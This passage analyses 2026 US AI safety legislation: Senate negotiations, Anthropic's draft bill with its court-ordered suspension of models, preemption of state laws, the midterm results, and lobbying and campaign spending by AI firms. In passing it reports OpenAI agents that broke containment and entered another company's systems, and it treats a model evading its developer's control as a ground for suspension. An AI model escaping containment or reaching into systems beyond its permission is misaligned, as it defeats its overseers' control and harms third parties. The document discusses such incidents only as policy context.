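The Senate negotiators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. With Thune involved, a bill had a realistic chance of reaching the Senate floor. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce one as early as the following week.

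They did not publish a text. The best account of the terms came from Reuters, which relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised it. The bill would have covered only models with the most advanced capabilities, and it had three main parts:

- **A duty of care.** Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This goes beyond a transparency law, because a company could publish and follow a safety plan and still fail in its duty if the plan was poor.
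- **Blocking power.** The government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.
- **Preemption.** The bill would override state AI laws.

The most serious reported dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. OpenAI had asked for something similar in June, whereas Google's plan relies on self-certification and private audits.

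The bill may also have been too narrow. Cruz said his work with the other two senators dealt with catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If he meant that as a complete list, the bill would have left out cyberattacks and loss of control, the dangers that the summer's incidents had made most visible.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, posted her concerns on X, and by 11 September Gold (2026) predicted in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the bill would struggle to pass. Cantwell had been sceptical about the timing for months. Just after Trump's June order, a reporter asked her whether Congress could pass something that year, and she answered, "It's June," according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the November elections, when they might have more control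 over the result, according to the same report. But some House Democrats wanted immediate action and asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the September recess until AI safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

Trump was a further obstacle. Thune told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that the threats from AI were "real" and that he believed the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails. Trump's public statements gave little support for that belief. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that a bipartisan bill might not appear before the election.

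None of these accounts mentions a clause on open-weight models. The reported power to block a model's release would apply at the right time for open weights, before they are published. But if the block lapsed during a court challenge, the developer could publish the weights before the court ruled.

### A blocked bill and a voluntary accord

In September, Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills from fast-track passage. One would reportedly have required developers to give the government access to a model for 45 days before release. The review in Trump's June order is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days.

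The fast-track procedure requires every senator to agree, so one objection can stop a bill. The failure shows that the bill had determined opponents, but not how many senators would have voted against it. A 45-day wait would delay revenue from a closed model. An open-weight developer could lose more, in influence, because programmers might adopt a rival's free model in the meantime.

On the day Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled, Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. The voluntary accord mainly provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). AP said the accord could lead to future regulation, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

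The accord is therefore a poor guide to what any signatory would accept in a law. Amodei wants a government agency with blocking power, Zuckerberg rejects any review before release, and Huang sees little need for new rules, yet all three could sign. It may still affect Meta somewhat, since the company's August essay did not mention outside audits.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching a draft bill to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* relayed the main terms. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, and a spokesperson called the policies "sensible", according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

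Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see the June framework written as a bill, so Anthropic drafted one and shared it with a few congressional offices. He added that it did not contain everything the company wanted in law. The draft is still strong evidence of what Anthropic was willing to accept.

The bill would work in this order:

1. A covered developer tests its models, publishes a safety plan and a report on each new model, protects whistleblowers, and reports serious incidents to the Commerce Department.
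2. An outside evaluator registered with Commerce periodically examines the company and its models. The company can pay the evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
3. If the evaluator finds an "imminent enumerated risk", it must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
4. Commerce can then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

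The judge could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

| | June framework | October draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that justifies a block | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | Narrower |
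| Other grounds | Missing tests or reports; an unqualified or poorly placed evaluator | None reported | Apparently narrower |
| Dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | The first three | Narrower |
| Who decides | An agency, with prior court approval as one option | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Narrower |
| What the order can stop | Further releases and, in extreme cases, a model in use | Adds internal use | Wider |
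| Reports of break-outs from testing | Not specified | Required if the model reaches outside systems | Wider |
| State law | Override only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Wider override, unless the bill is as strong as the framework |

Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the damage threshold from California law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the June draft of the Great American AI Act had the same figures. But California's SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft would also use them to decide when a judge can stop a model, so a high threshold would limit the government more than it does under SB 53. Cimino acknowledged that it was "probably time to re-evaluate"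 the figures.

The Hugging Face attack, for example, killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Thezvi argued that such an incident would trigger nothing under the draft, although any reasonable person would want it reported. If Cimino described the new reporting rule accurately, that is partly wrong, because OpenAI would have had to report agents that broke containment and entered another company's systems. But a judge probably could not have stopped the models unless Commerce could show that much worse damage was imminent.

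The threshold would also make it harder to stop a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Commerce would have to convince a judge that mass casualties were imminent, even if nobody was known to be planning an attack. If the developer meant to publish the weights, the judge would have to rule before publication. Because evaluations would be periodic, the evaluator might not have examined the model by then. The published summaries of the bill mention no rule for open weights that would solve this problem.

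The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary stop a model in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require the department to go to a judge first. Cimino compared this process to urgent workplace safety cases, and argued that the government should have to meet a meaningful standard because the power could be abused.

Anthropic has a particular reason to worry about abuse. The Trump administration barred it from Pentagon contracts in February, and the June export directive kept its best models offline for nearly three weeks, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* noted. The draft would prohibit every other federal department and officer from suspending a model. Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace export controls, so it might not prevent a similar directive.

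The most detailed objections came from people who generally want stricter rules. thezvi collected many of these objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, pointed out that Commerce would have to show in detail why nothing less than a suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would not defer to Commerce's judgment. The court would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thought this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

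Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with offering more than other labs had. He still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it would give officials little power to write further rules and a weaker shutdown power. But he accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might limit both powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. He preferred Anthropic's provisions on evaluators' access to information and their continuing presence at a company.

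Bullock's most practical complaint was that the government would register evaluators but not license them. Companies could then choose the cheapest or least demanding one. Anthropic's published proposals include assigning evaluators at random, which would prevent this, and Cimino said the company was still considering ways to stop "evaluator shopping". The FRONTIER Act deals with part of the problem by requiring licences.

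### Anthropic's terms for overriding state law

Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state AI rules only with a law at least as strong as the company's framework. Critics judged the preemption clause by that standard.

Anthropic said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Alex Bores objected that the draft fails this test because it is weaker than the company's framework, and the comparison of blocking powers supports him. Cimino partly conceded the point by promising to revise the clause to match the framework's intentions. Bores's objection is better than that of AFP's report, carried by Yeni Şafak, which concluded that the draft contradicted the June statement. That isn't quite right, since Anthropic was now proposing a federal law.

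According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical incident reports. Those subjects make up most of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law that Anthropic had supported in May. The draft would also override the evaluations that Anthropic was still backing in Massachusetts, if the state enacted them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) advised companies operating in several states to watch the override clause closely.

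According to Cimino, states would keep their whistleblower laws, child-protection rules and common law on liability. But Calvin read one provision as barring states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model's development or use, even to protect residents from an imminent catastrophe. That could affect cases already under way, since eight states suing OpenAI had asked for an order to stop the company from further testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

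Anthropic defended itself on political grounds, with Cimino writing that some members of Congress would hesitate to pass any law that did not limit state or federal regulation. He may have been right about the Republican Congress then in office, but the critics made the good point that Democrats were expected to win control within weeks and might not demand the same limits. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported on 20 October that the company was on the defensive.

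### Whether Anthropic held up the Senate bill

Around 23 October the financial news feed Newsquawk relayed a report from Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress. Unnamed sources had told Punchbowl that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. According to the report, Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks to the public and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power".

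The claim comes from anonymous sources and remains unconfirmed. Anthropic does not appear to have answered it publicly, and Cimino's statement about the leaked draft is not a reply to the claim.

Anthropic reportedly wanted risk reports to be published and a judge to decide each suspension. Both demands are believable because they match the draft. The first would have made the bill stricter by requiring more disclosure, while the second would have weakened it by removing a standing power from Commerce.

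The claim that Anthropic alone stopped the bill is less plausible. The talks had stalled by late September, and before that the senators disagreed about who should run the tests and how much power the government should have. A company cannot veto legislation, though senators may not want to introduce an AI safety bill that the best-known safety-minded lab opposes.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. From January they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though the question combined fears about AI with complaints about large buildings and electricity use.

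Politico reported in November that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would:

- override only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one;
- require reports on more kinds of safety incident;
- add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

The first change would turn the federal law from a uniform standard into a minimum. The July text would have overridden the 120-day evaluations in the Massachusetts Senate's bill. Under Trahan's new version, they could probably stand, because the federal reviews come only every six months. Companies would then have to follow the stricter state rules as well and would lose much of the consistency that OpenAI and the trade groups want from a federal law.

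Deciding which law is stricter may be difficult. California usually allows 15 days to report an incident, which is looser than the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act's July text, but its 24-hour deadline for emergencies is stricter. Congress would have to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or individual clauses.

More than two dozen House members from both parties prepared for the next Congress by joining a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond to AI incidents. Party leaders had not decided who would control AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their authority.

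By 4 December several bills and discussion drafts were circulating, AP reported, but lawmakers had no clear consensus on a final law. The leading ideas included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports. Some members wanted certain companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. A developer cannot shut down downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the sponsors would need either to limit the requirement to copies the developer controls, as SB 1047 did, or to accept that it could end open release for the companies it covered. Lawmakers also had not agreed whether to override state laws.

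Even with a Democratic majority, Democrats would have to win over at least four Republican senators, because the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March framework. They could probably find some on child protection, but not on mandatory tests, which the framework left out.

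## Lobbying, campaign money and the charge of self-interest

While legislators worked on these bills, AI companies and their executives spent record sums on lobbying and elections. Critics of mandatory testing accuse its supporters of trying to burden competitors. Others accuse chip sellers and the makers of open models of self-interest, because they would profit if testing were not required.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

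Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported record lobbying expenses for the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta, Google and Microsoft have spent millions a quarter for years, and their totals have grown much more slowly.

| Company | Recent quarter | Earlier quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million (Q2 2026) | $5.1 million (Q3 2023) | 17 percent |
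| Google | $3.57 million (Q2 2026) | $3 million (Q3 2023) | 19 percent |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million (Q2 2026) | $2.3 million (Q3 2023) | 17 percent |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million (Q3 2026) | $160,000 (2024 average) | 13 times as much |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million (Q3 2026) | $180,000 (2024 average) | 12 times as much |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million (Q3 2026) | about $440,000 (2024 average) | 3.5 times as much |

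The figures for the three largest spenders come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Their 2024 spending was probably similar, since Microsoft has reported at least $2 million every quarter since 2021 and Google regularly reports more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Anthropic's average comes from the filings that LegiList collects. OpenAI's average is an estimate based on Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, which reported that the company spent just under $3 million in 2025, roughly 70 percent more than in 2024.

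The watchdog group POGO put the combined lobbying spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI for the quarter at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. POGO may have counted payments to outside lobbying firms twice. Infobae attributed the gap to Nvidia's use of the tax code's definition of lobbying, which is broader than the one Anthropic and OpenAI use. That can't be right, because the choice of definition doesn't change the sum of three reported totals.

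Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety, privacy and energy in the second quarter, so the $5.99 million it spent is a poor measure of its effort on AI. Anthropic spent less in total but may have spent more than Meta on lobbying about frontier models. The forms don't break spending down by issue.

### Which bills they lobbied on

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists over a dozen bills, including the Chip Security Act, the 2027 defence bill and the AI OVERWATCH Act, on which the company lobbied about export controls and distillation. Anthropic also listed distillation as a separate subject, but did not name Representative Huizenga's distillation bill. In the first quarter it had contacted Congress and the White House, according to its earlier filing (Anthropic, 2026). In the second quarter it also contacted the Commerce and Treasury Departments, which fits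 the timing of the export control directive that took its best models offline in June.

Nvidia (2026) listed the same three bills in its first-quarter report, along with the Remote Access Security Act. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would reduce Nvidia's sales, but the two forms don't show this.

OpenAI gives less detail about its lobbying. In its filing for late 2025, on the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), it described its lobbying on the computer industry in eight words and named no bill. For the third quarter of 2026, it listed subjects including cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. This shows that OpenAI raised the antitrust issue with officials, though it doesn't contradict Chris Lehane's remark that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver.

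Meta's lobbying subjects in the second quarter included AI transparency. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that the Financial Times found the industry's main topics were rules on releasing new models, data centres, and whether developers make their models' parameters public. So companies were lobbying on open weights, even though few of them named a bill about the subject. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz listed open-source AI as a subject in late 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

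### Who pays for the political funds

Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates for Congress, but they can give unlimited sums to a super PAC. A super PAC is a committee that buys advertising for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them.

**Leading the Future**, a super PAC network, came first, in August 2025. It supports candidates who want a national AI framework instead of differing state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The Brockmans gave their own money, though critics sometimes call the network OpenAI's fund. In September 2026 Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to a New York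 Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Meta then set up two committees, one in August 2025 for California and the American Technology Excellence Project in September for state races elsewhere. Meta funds both itself, so they are better evidence of a company's wishes than Brockman's gifts. They also target the state legislators who write most of the laws Meta complains about.

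**Public First Action** supports candidates who favour stricter rules. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to it in February 2026, also from company funds. Other donors also fund its network, so Anthropic does not pay for every advertisement it buys.

**AnthroPAC**, which Anthropic registered on 3 April 2026, is a different kind of committee. It can give directly to candidates and plans to support both parties, but only employees can fund it, each giving at most $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

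Partisan tallies of what a senator "took from" an AI company often blur these distinctions. Federal Election Commission records list the employer of anyone who gives a candidate more than $200, so a careless tally can count an OpenAI engineer's personal donation as a gift from the company. A super PAC's advertisements may be worth far more to the senator, but the records don't list them as gifts to the senator. Checking such a claim requires looking up who gave the money and which committee received it.

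Executives personally spent much more than any of the lobbying totals. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that the Brockmans gave $50 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns, and that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million. These donors also have other interests, including cryptocurrency and taxes.

### The campaign over Alex Bores

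Leading the Future opposed only one candidate by name, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act on frontier safety plans and was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. The group's advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's own donors, co-founded Palantir (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

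Bores lost on 23 June with about 35 percent of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against him, but groups that favour stricter rules had spent well over twice as much for him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Lasher was the favourite from the start and had the retiring congressman's endorsement and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, so the result is weak evidence of what the AI groups on either side achieved. In his victory speech Lasher said he would take no direction from the AI companies.

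Bores warned that the campaign against him would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Election results would not show this effect, because they don't record the bills that legislators quietly drop. His fear is reasonable, though legislators in Illinois and Massachusetts voted for stricter bills than his during the campaign or just after it.

### How funded candidates fared in November

Both networks had supported candidates who won on 3 November. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, won after Leading the Future had spent more than $300,000 supporting him in the primaries. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, won her primary with more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee and then kept her seat. Miller and colleagues reported that both networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections by then.

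Most of the riskier candidates that Leading the Future backed lost. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost despite more than $2 million from one of its committees and $4.8 million from a closely linked super PAC. The House candidates Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana lost after receiving more than $500,000 each. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, who had championed state AI laws in the legislature, won the seat held by Gabe Evans, the sponsor of the House bill on American open models.

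Counting wins would overstate the networks' power, because Leading the Future spent most of its money on candidates who already expected to win. The losses don't prove the money was useless either, because Republicans lost almost everywhere that year. Many donors had hoped to repeat the 2024 success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, but according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, the evidence that Fairshake had swung elections was weak.

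### The charge against supporters of testing

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns rules meant for the public's benefit to its own advantage. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has long accused Anthropic of it. In August 2026 he said that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that license drivers), with long queues of models waiting for approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). A month later, in a discussion of antitrust exemptions, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that the companies' requests sounded like "moat digging", NDTV Profit reported. The worry about new competitors is the same in both cases.

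The argument doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. Testing has a large fixed cost, and a firm that already tests its models would pay little more under a mandate. If a full programme cost $50 million a year, an invented figure, that would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's reported annual revenue of $65 billion, but more than 8 percent of the revenue of a challenger making $600 million. Regulators would probably also learn what good testing looks like from the firms that do most of it, and might then write those firms' practices into the rules.

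Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", mostly by exempting firms below certain levels of revenue or training cost. Such exemptions answer the charge for start-ups and universities, but less well for the $600 million challenger, which would be above the $500 million threshold in Anthropic's framework. A firm of that size is also more of a threat to Anthropic than a university is.

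A better reply for that case is that the challenger's main obstacle is the price of computing power. If it spends $1 billion a year on AI research, a $50 million testing programme adds 5 percent. That could hurt, but it would rarely decide whether the company survives. Kahn added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules that large chains can meet more easily. The comparison supports having some rules, but it is weak evidence of how many AI developers would remain, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

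The best evidence for the charge of self-interest concerns the voluntary review that the White House was designing in July. The Information reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying to extend it to competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Some competitors wanted officials to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable. Each side wanted its rivals reviewed, but each also had a sensible public argument. Dangerous abilities usually appear first in the leading models, which supports concentrating on those, but they soon spread to other developers' models, which supports a wider review.

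### The charge against chip sellers and makers of open models

A test that delays or blocks a model can also delay Nvidia's chip sales. A developer that publishes weights gains users and influence, but if someone misuses the model, other people suffer most of the harm. Economists call this harm an externality. A company in that position would prefer no mandatory testing even if testing did far more good than harm, and it would have good reason to describe its preference as support for openness.

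Nvidia's Jensen Huang replied that companies already wait until they have a product that customers will appreciate. This argument is persuasive for faults that annoy customers, but it doesn't address a model that works perfectly for its buyer and also helps someone else attack a hospital.

Sacks's stronger defence of open models is that frontier AI is too powerful to leave in a few hands. Wider access is a public benefit that counting only misuse would leave out. Amodei partly agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but he thought open models only partly solve the problem because running them still takes a lot of computing power.

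Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action claimed that all the money was on the side of no regulation. That is wrong, since the groups that wanted stricter rules spent more in the Bores race. Anthropic also spent nearly as much as Nvidia on lobbying that quarter.

### Comparing positions with interests

The table sets each company's position in 2026 beside what it could gain and lose from it.

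| Company | Position | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory tests, power to block, tighter chip exports, action on distillation | Competitors pay for tests it already runs; copying becomes harder | The government could stop its own models |
| OpenAI | Compulsory tests before release; signed the open-weights letter | The same | Delayed launches; more free alternatives to its paid models |
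| Google | Self-certification through an industry body | Light duties, and influence over the standards | Some loss of sales to free models, since it also signed the letter |
| Meta | No review before release; fewer barriers to open models | Free choice of what to publish; pressure on companies that sell access | Little |
| Microsoft | Helped to organise the letter; no recent detailed plan on testing | Its cloud business can host anyone's models | Competition for OpenAI, in which it invested |
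| Nvidia | Support for open weights; no need for new rules | More customers for chips | Little |

Every company could gain something from its position, but this is less damning than it sounds because a critic can find a commercial motive for almost any policy. A fairer test is whether the theory predicts which companies want which policies. The capture argument, that large firms that already test their models want mandates to burden competitors, does only moderately well. It predicts that Google and Meta would want mandates, since both have safety policies and far more money than any challenger, yet Google prefers self-certification and Meta rejects review before release. The matching charge against opponents of mandates predicts Nvidia's and Meta's positions better, though OpenAI publishes open-weight models and still asks for compulsory tests.

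Some positions plainly have commercial downsides for the companies behind them. Anthropic asked for an agency that could block its models and for fines that grow with worldwide revenue. By signing the July letter, OpenAI made it harder for itself to seek protection from free competitors. Elon Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 could have cost xAI money, though the bill would also have burdened OpenAI, his main rival.

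Other positions changed as the companies' business interests did. Altman expressed regret about OpenAI's closed approach days after DeepSeek's R1 became a free competitor. Zuckerberg grew cautious about open release while Meta was spending heavily on a new research team, and campaigned for open models again once Meta had some to publish. Microsoft backed licences in 2023, when its AI business depended mainly on OpenAI, and promoted open weights after it had begun distributing them. Anthropic's October draft required the government to go through a judge before a shutdown, four months after officials had in effect forced the company's best models offline. In each case the company also had a respectable reason for its position, and the timing alone can't show whether that reason or commercial interest mattered more.

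Self-interest explains less well why OpenAI moved from supporting licences to supporting voluntary tests and then compulsory ones. Its main commercial interest, selling access to closed models, hardly changed over those years, while the party in power and the abilities of OpenAI's models both changed.

### What spending and motives can show

Research on corporate influence over AI policy measures effort better than results. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168 percent more than three years earlier. This is good evidence of how widespread lobbying on AI has become. But the count treats someone who raised AI once for a hospital chain the same as a full-time lobbyist for OpenAI, and it doesn't show whether either of them changed a law.

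Critics also disagree about what capture would look like. Sacks expects it to produce rules that are too strict. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of lobbying to "stymie regulation" and cites the company's $1.02 million in expenses for the first quarter of 2026. The sum alone doesn't show whether OpenAI was lobbying for stricter or looser rules.

Comparing what a company asked for with what it got is more informative, as with Anthropic's letter on SB 1047. In December 2025 Congress left out of the defence bill a measure that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credited Nvidia's lobbying. Nvidia's spending may have helped it then, but a year later, after Nvidia's most expensive quarter of lobbying ever, the Commerce Department tightened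 the chip rules anyway.

Suppose a company claims X, for example that new models could help someone make a biological weapon. How much its claim should move a lawmaker depends on a ratio:

weight of the claim = P(company claims X, if X is true) ÷ P(company claims X, if X is false)

If a company would profit from claiming X and would claim it whether or not it was true, the claim is almost no evidence for or against X. The lawmaker has to look at something the company doesn't control, such as an outside laboratory's test results. A claim that costs the company money is usually stronger evidence, because the company would have had less reason to make it if it were false.

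A matching interest also doesn't show that someone is insincere. Anthropic's founders worried about dangerous AI before they had a product to sell, and built a company around that worry. People who believe in open software are likewise more likely to start companies that publish their models. In both cases the belief may have led to the business, but a critic who sees only the finished company could easily assume that the business led to the belief.
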